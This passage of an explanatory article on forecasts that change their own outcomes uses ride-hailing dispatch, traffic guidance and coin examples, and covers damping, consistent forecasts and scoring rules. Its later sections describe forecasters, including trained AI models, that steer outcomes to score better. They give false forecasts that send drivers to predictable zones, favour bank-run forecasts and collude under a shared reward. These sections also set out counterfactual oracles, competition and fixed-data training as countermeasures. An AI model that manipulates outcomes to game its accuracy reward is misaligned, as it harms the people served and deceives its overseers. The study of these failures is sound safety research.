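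Staggered retraining can also stabilize linked zones. When zones A and B retrained together, their forecasts of 110 and 90 moved further apart each round. If they take turns, each zone retrains half as often and both forecasts approach 100. A moves to 88, then B to 98.8, A to 106.5, B to 104.6, A to 98.9 and B to 96.6.

**Counting drivers already on their way** prevents dispatch from filling the same shortage twice, a risk under the reactive policy in the Manhattan simulation. If only 80% of these drivers usually arrive, dispatch should count each as 0.8 of a driver, because counting them in full would leave part of the shortage unfilled.

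**A fixed schedule** is a fallback when the cause of the swings is unclear. Sending 27 drivers every hour breaks the loop, and in normal conditions the zone loses 46 requests, about as many as at the stable point. On a wet day when 160 requests would otherwise go unserved, the zone loses 106 with this schedule. A stable forecaster that accounts for rain would reduce that to 73.

When the platform switches back, a forecaster retrained during the fallback starts again at 46, close to the stable point. But the gain is still −1.2, so without damping the swings would return and reach their full size after about two years of monthly retraining. The platform should also require a longer calm period to leave the fallback than it took to enter it. Otherwise, the switching could itself become a slow oscillation.

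### Matching the remedy to the instability

| What happens | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast changes sides at each retraining (gain of −1 or lower) | Damping, or averaging several rounds of data | Slower learning where the loop is weak |
| The forecast grows faster each round (gain above 1) | Holdout records, or a penalty on large forecasts | A biased forecast, and worse service in holdout hours |
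| The forecast climbs slowly towards a distant stable point (gain just below 1) | A step larger than 1, after measuring the gain | Growing swings if the true gain is much lower |
| Losses overshoot after each new version, then partly recover | Waiting for the response to settle before retraining | Out-of-date forecasts while waiting |
| Dispatch switches abruptly at a threshold | A gradual response with damping, or a mixture of past forecasters | Drivers sent to smaller shortages, or continued swings in service |
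| Linked zones or agents overcorrect together | Staggered updates, or damping for all of them | Each one adapts more slowly |
| More drivers arrive than the zone needs | Counting drivers already on their way | Unfilled shortages if some never arrive |
| Service swings for an unknown reason | A fixed schedule while engineers measure the gain | No response to unusual days |

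## Forecasting the response along with the demand

The platform can predict how dispatch will respond to a forecast and publish a number that already includes the effect of that response. Damping and dispatch limits only contain the swings caused by a forecast that leaves this effect out. In the zone that loses 100 requests an hour without extra drivers and has a gain of −1.2, the forecast that remains correct after dispatch responds is 100/2.2, or about 45.5 lost requests an hour. Damped retraining finds this number by trial, but a forecaster with separate estimates of the 100 and the −1.2 can calculate it before anyone acts.

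Keeping the two numbers separate helps when one of them changes. Suppose the platform cuts dispatch's response from 60 drivers per 100 lost requests to 25, changing the gain to −0.5. The forecaster can recalculate immediately and publish a forecast of 66.7 lost requests. A forecaster fitted only to last month's records would still publish 45.5, and the zone would lose 77 requests.

### Travel times that hold once drivers know them

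Traffic engineers worked on this problem in the 1990s while planning systems to warn drivers of congestion before it formed. If a message predicts a jam on one road, drivers may take another, and the jam forms there instead. In *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*, Bottom (2000) calls guidance consistent when the forecasts behind it still hold after drivers react to it.

Bottom divides the calculation into three steps. The first computes traffic conditions from drivers' route choices, the second turns those conditions into messages, and the third predicts drivers' route choices after they receive the messages. A consistent forecast is a fixed point, meaning that running all three steps returns the same forecast. *An Iterative Routing/Assignment Method for Anticipatory Real-Time Route Guidance* (1991) had already looked for such a point by repeating the loop inside a traffic simulation.

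Suppose drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus 40 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, and road B takes 25 minutes plus 20 minutes times its share. If the forecast times are equal, half the drivers take A. That share rises by 5 percentage points for each minute that A is forecast to be faster.

Each extra minute in the forecast then lowers A's actual advantage by three minutes, so using each result as the next forecast would produce growing swings. Bottom tests a standard remedy, the method of successive averages, which moves the forecast all the way to the first result, halfway to the second, a third of the way to the third, and so on.

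| Round | Forecast advantage of A | Share taking A | Time on A | Time on B | Resulting advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 min | 50% | 30 min | 35 min | 5 min |
| 2 | 5 min | 75% | 40 min | 30 min | −10 min |
| 3 | −2.5 min | 37.5% | 25 min | 37.5 min | 12.5 min |
| 4 | 2.5 min | 62.5% | 35 min | 32.5 min | −2.5 min |
| 5 | 1.25 min | 56.25% | 32.5 min | 33.75 min | 1.25 min |

The method reaches the fixed point this quickly only because the numbers are convenient. The arithmetic is the same as in damped retraining, but here the swings happen inside a simulation, so real drivers see only the final forecast, which is correct.

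A consistent forecast does not necessarily produce the shortest average journey. The average here is 33.0 minutes, but it would be 32.4 if only 46% of drivers used A.

On a small test network, the method of successive averages found a consistent forecast in every case where the simulation was only moderately random. A variant that also averages the forecasts was two to four times as fast in many of these cases. When the simulation was highly random, the results varied so much that Bottom doubted they could guide drivers reliably.

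The calculation also has to finish before conditions change. A control centre might recalculate every 15 minutes, and extra rounds would make the forecast more consistent but also older by the time drivers receive it. Bottom, Ben-Akiva and colleagues examined such trade-offs in *Investigation of route guidance generation issues by simulation with DynaMIT* (1999), using a simulation system intended for traffic centres.

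### Heatmaps that learn from simulated drivers

Haferkamp and colleagues apply a similar method to ride-hailing. Each driver who becomes idle receives a personal heatmap of 100 places to wait. The score for each place is

expected cancellations − drivers already there or on their way − travel time,

with each term scaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the map counts drivers who are on their way, a place becomes less attractive to the next driver as soon as someone chooses it.

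Expected cancellations depend on where drivers will go, which depends on the map. The researchers therefore start by assuming no cancellations, simulate 20 afternoons, and record where and when riders cancel because no driver is near. They put those cancellations into the map and simulate again, for 20 rounds in all. They simulate Manhattan and Brooklyn separately, each with 200 drivers and 6,400 requests over eight hours, sampled from real Uber and Lyft trips.

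| Method | Cancelled in Manhattan | Cancelled in Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers go to the nearest waiting place | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| Central planning from a demand forecast | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Heatmap after the first round | about 2.6% | about 6.8% |
| Heatmap after all rounds | 2.2% | 5.7% |

*Idle vehicle repositioning for dynamic ride-sharing* (Pouls, Meyer and Ahuja, 2020) introduces the central planning method. Every few minutes, the method sends idle cars to cover the demand forecast for the next half hour, and it takes that forecast as given.

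Most of the improvement came simply from moving drivers towards likely shortages. Learning how drivers respond to the map cut cancellations by a further 0.4 percentage points in Manhattan and 1.1 in Brooklyn, nearly all of it within five rounds. Leaving out the count of drivers already in an area or on their way there raised cancellations to 3.0% in Manhattan and 7.4% in Brooklyn.

These results assume that every driver goes to the place with the highest score. Haferkamp and colleagues also simulated drivers who gave some weight to where riders had recently asked for cars, with some chasing those places and others avoiding them. With the map tuned to obedient drivers, cancellations in Manhattan rose from 2.2% to about 13% as that weight grew. With a simpler map that showed only expected demand, a small weight reduced cancellations from 7.0% to 5.5%, probably because it spread drivers out,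 but a large weight raised them to 16.2%. Relearning the map with disobedient drivers made little difference in the few cases the researchers tried.

### Deciding where a bonus is worth paying

A platform that pays drivers to move also has to predict whether the extra drivers will bring in enough to cover the bonuses. Suppose 40 drivers in a zone would find riders anyway, and a $1 bonus attracts three more, each of whom completes a trip worth $15 to the platform. The new trips bring in $42 after their own bonuses, but the platform also pays $40 to the drivers who were already there, so it gains $2. If 60 drivers were already there, it would lose $18, no matter how many riders were still waiting.

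Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, use this reasoning to set the driver bonuses on a surge map. Their method starts with a set of bonuses and predicts how many drivers will stay, move to a nearby zone, go offline or come online. It then matches the predicted drivers to riders, works out how a small change in each bonus would affect profit, and adjusts the bonuses. It repeats these steps for up to two minutes before the platform publishes the map.

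In nine tests based on New York taxi trips, each with roughly 1,400 zones, the full method produced 2.38% to 8.43% more profit than the best alternative, a quick rule that already accounted for shortages, the value of trips and drivers' responsiveness. In the test with the largest gain, profit was 6,548 without bonuses, 8,276 with the quick rule and 8,974 with the full method. As with the heatmaps, a rough prediction of the response produced most of the benefit.

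The method can also limit how much bonuses differ between neighbouring zones. In a smaller artificial city with half as many available drivers as riders, the limit had this effect:

| Largest difference between neighbours | Profit compared with no bonuses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +28.6% |
| 1 | +31.3% |
| 2 | +32.0% |
| No limit | +29.0% |

A moderate limit therefore keeps most of the gain from targeting. The drop in the last row occurred because the search, run without a limit, failed to find a map as good as the smoother ones that were still available. It does not show that sharp differences are harmful in themselves.

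The New York tests use real trips to represent demand, but the researchers themselves chose the figures for drivers' responses and the number of offline drivers. Each test also covers a single two-minute period, so it cannot show what happens when the platform retrains on the results.

### What Lyft learned from moving many drivers at once

In their INFORMS paper on driver incentives, Ong, Freund and Crapis describe a system of this kind that Lyft has used across its market. Drivers see a zone with a fixed bonus, qualify by entering the zone, and receive the money after their next ride.

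Lyft's first version estimated what one more driver would be worth in each place and set bonuses accordingly. That estimate was accurate for small changes but failed when many drivers moved. Suppose a zone has ten requests and six drivers, and a seventh driver would be worth $15. If the platform uses that figure to attract 20 more drivers, it values them at $300 in total, but only four will find a rider, so they are worth $60.

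Lyft sometimes spent up to 15 times its budget on bonuses, and the resulting damage to the market forced it to withdraw the product from a major city. The replacement chooses all drivers' destinations together, then funds their bonuses from a budget tied to each location. Lyft extended it to all 320 of its cities in just over a year. The company reports 0.5% more bookings, worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and a 13% fall in drivers' cancellation rate.

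The failure is good evidence that a prediction for one driver can mislead a platform that moves hundreds of them. The success is harder to interpret, because Lyft also replaced a heatmap of constantly changing fares with fixed bonuses. Drivers may have responded to knowing what they would be paid as much as to better planning.

Moving many cars can also slow the traffic they drive in. The repositioning model by Zhang and colleagues includes this effect, using a curve that relates the number of vehicles in a district to the total distance they cover. Suppose 1,000 vehicles average 24 km/h, and adding 100 cuts the average to 21 km/h. They now cover 23,100 km an hour instead of 24,000, and each trip takes longer, so cars become free later. In a congested district, a platform that ignores this will overestimate how much its extra drivers reduce the shortage.

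### Forecasting the result of each action

All these methods predict what the downstream agents will do. If one dispatch program makes the decision, the forecaster can avoid that step by giving a separate forecast for each action. Suppose the first 20 drivers sent to the zone each serve two extra riders an hour, and later drivers serve fewer:

| Drivers sent | Forecast of lost requests |
|---|---|
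| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 45 |

If the platform earns $5 per ride and pays $8 to move a driver, each of the first two groups of ten drivers brings in $100 and costs $80. A third group would bring in only $50, so dispatch sends 20 drivers and the zone loses 60 requests, as the table predicts. If dispatch sent 30 instead, the forecast for 30 would apply. Changing the dispatch rule does not make the table wrong, because its forecasts don't depend on the rule.

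Learning such a table requires records of similar hours in which dispatch sent different numbers of drivers. If it always sends 20 on dry Monday mornings, the other rows are guesses. Randomly varying the number of drivers slightly would help fill in those rows and keep the effect of drivers separate from the effect of rain.

A table of forecasts for each action is less useful when hundreds of drivers read the same heatmap. A driver who learns that a zone pays $28 an hour if five others go and $20 if 30 go still has to guess how many will. A single consistent forecast, or a personal map that updates as drivers choose, removes the need to guess.

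### Estimating the distribution map and then optimising

The platform can use the same approach to choose the forecaster's own parameters. It deploys a few models, fits a formula for how the data change with the model, and searches for the best model according to that formula. This is called plug-in optimisation because the search uses an estimated distribution map in place of the unknown true one.

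In the coin example, a forecaster could try θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.4. For tosses with X = +1, heads would come up 74% and 78% of the time, respectively. The slope is ε = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, and subtracting the announcement's effect gives μ = 0.2. The formula for the optimum then gives θ = 0.33, which repeated retraining would never reach.

The result depends on how accurately the forecaster estimates ε. The table shows the average squared error when the forecaster has the correct μ but may have the wrong ε.

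| Estimate of ε | Chosen θ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 0.20 | 0.194 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.33 | 0.183 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.200 |

Overestimating the response by 0.1 is worse here than ignoring it. With 1,000 tosses under each model, the standard error of ε is about 0.1, so errors of that size are likely. With 10,000 tosses each, it falls to about 0.03.

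More data cannot correct a formula that has the wrong shape. If people react only when a forecast crosses a threshold, a straight line fitted to their responses to two models may badly mispredict their response to a third. A simple formula can still be better when data are scarce, because a flexible one needs many more deployments. The platform should then test the chosen model on a small share of its traffic before relying on it.

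The coin forecaster lowers its error partly by making the coin more lopsided, so a smaller forecast error does not necessarily mean better service. A platform that wants to improve service should instead aim to lose fewer requests at an acceptable cost.

### When the model of the response is wrong

Bottom gives an example in which a small mistake about drivers' knowledge leads to gridlock. In each period, 100 vehicles choose among three routes, and an accident cuts the capacity of the first to 10. A roadside sign stands where the first two routes separate, and drivers on the third never pass it.

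The traffic model assumes that everyone knows about the accident before setting out. It therefore predicts that only 40 vehicles will reach the sign, and that sending 75% of them to the second route will leave 10 on the first. But drivers learn of the accident only at the sign, so the usual 50 arrive and about 13 continue on the first route, which can take only 10. The queue grows every period until it blocks both routes. If the sign had sent 80% of drivers to the second route, traffic could have kept moving indefinitely.

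Xu and colleagues found much smaller losses. They changed the figures for drivers' responses at random by up to 50%, chose bonuses using the altered figures, and measured profit with the original ones. Profit fell by 0.24% to 3.25% on average, depending on the size of the errors and the supply of drivers, and by 7.6% in the worst case. The losses were probably smaller because their test starts afresh and lasts one period, whereas in Bottom's queue the effects of each mistake carry over into the next period.

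Retraining can correct some errors in the response model. Suppose the platform believes the gain is −0.8 when it is really −1.2. It first publishes 100/1.8 = 55.6, and the zone loses only 33. The platform then estimates how many requests it would have lost without dispatch:

33.3 + 0.8 × 55.6 = 77.8.

Its next forecast is 77.8/1.8 = 43.2, followed by 46.0, and the forecasts settle at the correct 45.5. If ĝ is the estimated gain, each round multiplies the gap by

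(g − ĝ)/(1 − ĝ).

This is the same as damping with a step of 1/(1 − ĝ). With an estimated gain of −0.8, the forecast would settle for any true gain between −2.6 and 1.

An accurate forecast can therefore hide a wrong response model. In this example, the platform's model ends up estimating that the zone would lose 82 requests without extra drivers, when it would lose 100. The platform would undervalue dispatching extra drivers and might send too few. Because the forecast errors have disappeared, it would have to vary the number of drivers deliberately to find the mistake.

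### When agents change their strategy

A response model describes how agents behaved in the past, but they may have reasons to change. In the simulations by Haferkamp and colleagues, drivers who preferred short moves earned about as much as those who followed the map and spent less time driving to new places, so other drivers might copy them. But the strategy works only while enough drivers still follow the map. If everyone chose the nearest waiting place, about 12% of riders would cancel.

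Suppose half of the zone's drivers stop following the platform, so the gain changes from −1.2 to −0.6. A forecast of 45.5 would then be far too low, because the zone would lose 73 requests. If the platform keeps its old response model but retrains on new records, the forecast comes within one request of the new stable point, 62.5, after three rounds. If the platform retrains monthly, this takes three months, and drivers' behavior may change again during that time.

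Some responses change faster. Wang and Fielbaum's AI drivers accepted far more of the platform's offers once they could read its rules. A platform that had fitted its response model while the rules were hidden would have badly underestimated its payments on the first day of disclosure. It could reduce this risk by disclosing the rules to some drivers first and measuring the change, although their behaviour might change again once all drivers knew the rules.

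### When another company acts on the forecast

The ride-hailing methods above assume that the platform that makes the forecast also sets the bonuses or draws the map. An outside forecasting company may not know its client's dispatch rule or when the client changes it. The company can partly solve this problem by giving a forecast for each possible number of drivers and letting the client choose how many to send. It still needs to know afterwards how many drivers the client sent, or it cannot tell a fall in demand from a good response.

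With several clients, each one's result also depends on what the others do. Suppose a zone is short of 20 drivers, and two delivery companies each send enough drivers to fill whatever shortage the forecaster publishes. If it publishes 20, 40 drivers arrive. For the forecast to match the shortage left after both companies respond, it must equal 20 minus twice itself, which gives 20/3, or about 6.7. Each company then sends about seven drivers on average, and the zone is still short by about seven.

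With nine such companies, the true forecast would be 2, even though the original shortage would still be 20. A company that understands this has a reason to send more drivers than the forecast suggests, which would make the forecast false. The forecast also fails if a company leaves without the forecaster knowing. If one of the two companies left, the published forecast would be a shortage of 6.7 drivers, but the actual shortage would be 13.3.

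The companies could avoid this by reporting how many drivers they have on the way, so that the forecaster can update its estimate of the remaining shortage after each commitment. That would require competitors to share operational information and to trust each other not to reserve places for drivers who never arrive.

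## Keeping the forecaster from steering the outcome

Retraining can settle on forecasts that match the outcomes, but a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may still gain by changing those outcomes. A forecast that makes events easier to predict can earn a better score than an honest one.

The coin that responds to its forecast shows why. If the forecaster announces a chance a and the true chance is then p, the average squared error is

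(a − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the coin is, and is largest when p is 50%. For tosses with X = +1, the two forecasts that Perdomo and colleagues contrast have these errors:

| Forecast | True chance | Error from a wrong forecast | Unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable point) | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
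| 83.3% (performative optimum) | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

For the exaggerated forecast, the drop in unpredictability is about twice the cost of the exaggeration.

Plain retraining would lead away from this forecast, but a platform could still select it by accident. If the platform ran both versions live and kept the one with the lower error, it would usually keep the exaggerating version. The difference in error would reach twice its standard error after about 29,000 tosses under each version. Kehrenberg and colleagues say the optimum is typically the more desirable target because it has the lowest error, which is reasonable only if the platform wants nothing besides low error.

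In ride-hailing, the most predictable zone may be one without enough drivers. In the earlier spiral-down example, 80 people wanted a ride on half the days and 120 on the others, and dispatch sent one driver for each trip in the forecast. A forecast of 120 gets everyone a ride, but its average squared error is 800 because only 80 trips take place on quiet days. A forecast of 80 has no error because the zone then completes exactly 80 trips every day, but 40 people go without a ride on each busy day.

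### Steering over many rounds

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses a forecaster that minimises its total error over many rounds and knows how people respond to its forecasts. Suppose an event would happen 70% of the time without a forecast, and the forecast has a weight of 10% in determining the actual chance. If nothing carries over between rounds, the error-minimising forecast is 72.5%, and the event happens 70.3% of the time.

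The exaggeration grows if each outcome makes a repeat more likely. Suppose the rest of the chance depends 80% on the last round and 20% on the natural rate, and the forecaster gives each round half the weight of the one before. In the long run it predicts 76.4%, while the event happens 72.3% of the time. A forecaster that only fitted the latest records would settle at 70%, which would match the actual frequency.

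For example, exaggerating the effectiveness of a drug with a placebo effect makes the drug work slightly better, but also makes it harder for patients to find the best drug.

In a self-negating loop, the error-minimising forecast is too cautious instead. If the forecast in the first example pushed the chance away from itself with a weight of 20%, retraining would settle on an accurate forecast of 63.3%. The error-minimising forecaster would announce 61.4%, and the event would happen 63.7% of the time. Tsoy and colleagues find that when such feedback is strong and the forecaster updates before people have adapted, its forecasts can jump between extremes. In their traffic example, drivers then swing from one road to the other.

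### Whether a different scoring rule helps

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if only the honest forecast earns the best expected score, assuming that forecasts cannot affect outcomes. Squared error is one such rule.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule solves the problem in general. A forecast is self-consistent if it matches the outcome it produces. For every such rule, there is a case where the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast and exactly one forecast is self-consistent, yet a different forecast scores higher. If the response is smooth and drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome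 a probability of zero.

They also limit how dishonest it can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no event,

gap between forecast and true chance ≤ L × |a − ½|,

where L is the most that the true chance can move per unit of forecast. For the coin, L is 0.2 and the limit is 6.7 percentage points, which is exactly the gap in the table. The distance from the stable point is at most L/(1 − L) × |a − ½|, or 8.3 points, which is also exact. A forecaster with little influence therefore cannot gain from a large exaggeration.

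With more than two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities can still be substantial, though it is at most L times the forecast's distance from one that gives every outcome the same probability. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, and the highest-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities in straight-line distance.

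For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make the gap between the forecast and the true chance as small as the designer likes. Their proof uses a rule whose penalties for error rise exponentially with the forecast. If the rule held the coin's gap to one percentage point, the best forecast would be 76.25%, and heads would come up 75.25% of the time. But the rule would penalize a small error near a true chance of two thirds about 28 times as heavily as the same error near one half. If the coin responded to the forecast with a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the ratio would be about 4,000. A model trained with such a rule might predict badly wherever the penalties were low. They also prove that every rule this precise has the same defect, and that for three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

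In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the reward for manipulation. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the analysis covers only particular forms of response to the forecast.

Another approach removes unpredictability from the score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, estimate it from repeated outcomes and subtract it. If a share h of n tosses under the same forecast come up heads, the penalty is

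(h − a)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals only the first term of the squared error, which is zero for the stable forecast and 0.0044 for the exaggerated one. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, so it cannot score a forecast of a one-off event.

### When an honest forecast does harm

Even a rule that rewarded only honest forecasts would not always be enough to keep the forecaster from steering the outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond by withdrawing money or leaving it in. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The penalty based on repeated outcomes would be zero for all three, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run least likely.

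Squared error is worse because it favors a forecast that makes a bank run likely. The formula for the readers' response implies that the lowest possible error, 0.054, comes from announcing a run as certain, which gives the bank a 94.6% chance of suffering one. The best forecast that keeps a run unlikely, about 3%, has a higher error of 0.078.

Plain retraining moves the forecast to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any above, regardless of which self-consistent forecast would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than optimising the choice of forecast, because the result depends on chance details such as the starting point. However, a forecaster that happened to start at 65% would still move to 90%, which could harm the bank's customers.

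### Forecasts that influence which action is taken

The previous section suggested giving dispatch a separate forecast for each action, so that the forecasts stay correct whatever dispatch does. Even then, the forecaster can influence which action dispatch takes. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to ride-hailing.

Suppose a spare driver has a 50% chance of finding a rider in zone A and a 25% chance in zone B, and dispatch picks the zone with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, dispatch sends the driver to A, where the average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces 20% for A and 25% for B, the driver goes to B and the error falls to 0.1875. The driver then finds riders half as often, and because the driver never goes to A, there is no data to show that the forecast for A was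 false.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. One solution is to reward the forecaster for the result as well as for accuracy. If the forecaster earns 1 point when the driver finds a rider, plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error), honest forecasts earn 0.65 on average and the false ones 0.41. This works if the weight on accuracy is smaller than the difference in results between the two actions, which is 0.25 here. The platform must also put a value on every result that matters, including drivers' time and the riders it loses elsewhere.

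Sometimes sending the driver to the zone with the lower forecast can also help, but it is not enough on its own. If dispatch follows the higher forecast 90% of the time, the false forecasts still have a lower average error than the honest ones (0.203 against 0.244). The remedy, which Boeken and colleagues trace to Chen and others, is to divide each error by the probability of the action taken. Errors on the rare trips to A are then multiplied by ten, and the totals become 0.53 for the false forecasts and 0.44 for the honest ones.

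This loses 2.5 riders for every 100 drivers, because ten of those drivers go to the worse zone. Randomising less often loses fewer riders but makes the scores noisier, since one trip in a hundred would have to count a hundred times. The method also requires dispatch to know the exact probabilities and to occasionally try every possible action, including terrible ones.

### Making forecasters compete

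*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the reward for steering by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add to zero. Sending a driver to a more predictable zone improves every forecaster's accuracy equally, so no forecaster's score changes.

In the driver example, suppose dispatch uses the higher of two forecasts for each zone. If both forecasters announce 20% for A and 25% for B, the driver goes to B and both score zero. Either forecaster could do better by announcing the true 50% for A, so the shared false forecast does not last. That announcement would send the driver to A, and the forecaster who made it would score 0.09 while the other's score would fall.

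Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters who know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads to the best action, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The platform doesn't have to assign a value to each outcome in the score or compare every action separately. It can repeatedly divide the actions in half, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

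Forecasts for actions that dispatch does not take may still be inaccurate, since nothing tests them. Dispatch can fix this by occasionally choosing at random among the options it considers good enough. Unlike dividing errors by probabilities, this never requires dispatch to try a terrible option.

The assumption that the forecasters know the same things is harder to meet. Suppose the second forecaster wrongly puts A at 40% and B at 45%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 50% for A and 25% for B, the driver goes to A and the forecaster gains 0.01. If it instead reports 20% for A, the driver goes to B, where the second forecaster's error is larger, and the first gains 0.04. Competition has replaced the reward for steering the driver toward easy outcomes with a reward for outcomes that the rival misjudges. Using two copies of one model would make the forecasters' knowledge more similar.

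Two forecasters whose scores add up to zero can't both raise their scores by colluding. Collusion becomes a problem if they also share a reward. For example, if a platform kept or replaced the pair according to their average accuracy, both would again have a reason to make the city more predictable.

Hudson tested the method by training small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training accounted for how each forecast would change the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. Competition also trained steering out of models that had already learned it. The version that gave slightly different forecasts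 to the two sides removed steering faster than training as if only on historical data.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

If nobody sees a forecast, it cannot change the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this fact in a design called the counterfactual oracle. With a small probability, the system hides its answer from people, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. When people do see the answer, the system gets no reward. The highest-scoring answer is therefore the best prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual outcome to the reward.

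The drawback is that published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with the forecast hidden made 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

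For the ride-hailing zone with a gain of −1.2, the hidden episodes are the holdout hours described earlier. The forecaster would learn to announce 100 lost requests, the number that would be lost without extra drivers. This forecast would be wrong if made public, but dispatch can use it to decide how many drivers to send. The design especially suits warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want answers that their own precautions will make false.

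Rare hidden episodes make learning slow. If the platform hides 1% of hours, it gets about seven scored hours per zone each month. With outcome noise of 20 requests, their average has a standard error of about 7.5 requests. Hiding 5% reduces that to 3.3, but about 55 more riders go without a car in every hidden hour than at the stable point. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the hidden episodes occur only inside the system's planning model. That would spare the riders, but the forecasts would be only as good as the model.

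The design also fails if people can get similar information from another source. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. On a ride-hailing platform, drivers who can't see the forecast for their zone might check a rival's heatmap or follow the forecasts still visible for neighbouring zones.

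### Training on fixed past data

Developers can also train a forecaster only on events that are already over. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) does this with resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A language model makes several forecasts for each question, and training favours those closer to the known answer. Nothing the model writes can change that answer, so training doesn't reward the model for steering the outcome.

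*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions. No result of using the forecaster may influence the current training run, and developers must choose between saved versions by their performance on the fixed data. This rules out the live comparison that would have selected the exaggerated coin forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the concern behind the design, which is that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might find it useful to make the world more predictable.

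The feedback loop remains under this restriction, because Bengio and colleagues let developers retrain the forecaster on a larger dataset that includes outcomes observed later. The coin forecaster would still move from 70% towards 75% over successive training runs, and developers would still have to check whether such a loop settles. In the bank example, they would also have to choose between self-consistent forecasts. Bengio and colleagues give that choice to a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit, so someone could tell it to prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one.

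Their case for safety is a mathematical argument, not an experiment. It assumes, among other things, that training does not happen to favour the few forecasters that would cause serious harm. Hudson warns that training only on fixed historical data may not be enough, because the model might behave differently once people use it in a setting where it can tell that its forecasts matter.

### Steering in trained models

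*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether models learn to steer outcomes without being asked to. In the simplest test, the model forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the model's forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round. Steering this way adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round but makes the first number predictable in the next.

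Models did not learn to steer the outcome under ordinary gradient training, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its current error. Adding population-based training often led them to do so. This method trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A model that has made its own environment easier to predict scores better at the next comparison, so its parameters spread. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way also changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it.

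A ride-hailing company could set up the same selection without noticing. If it ran a separate forecaster in each of 20 cities and every month copied the most accurate ones to the other cities, it might spread a forecaster that kept its zones short of drivers. Krueger and colleagues suggest moving models between environments during training, so that none benefits from changes it caused. This method worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation.

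*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a language model on records of its own behaviour taught it to make narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. This does not show that the model changed its behaviour to improve its score.

The experiments by Hudson and by Krueger and colleagues show that trained models can learn to steer outcomes in artificial settings where steering was easy and was rewarded quickly. The experiments did not measure how often this happens in forecasters that companies use.

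A platform can detect some kinds of steering by comparing the forecasts and outcomes in its own records. In the coin example, this would show that events forecast at 83% happen only 77% of the time. This comparison would not reveal a problem with a 90% forecast of a bank run, or with the zone that completes exactly 80 trips a day. To detect steering in those cases, someone has to try a different forecast or send more drivers and see what happens.
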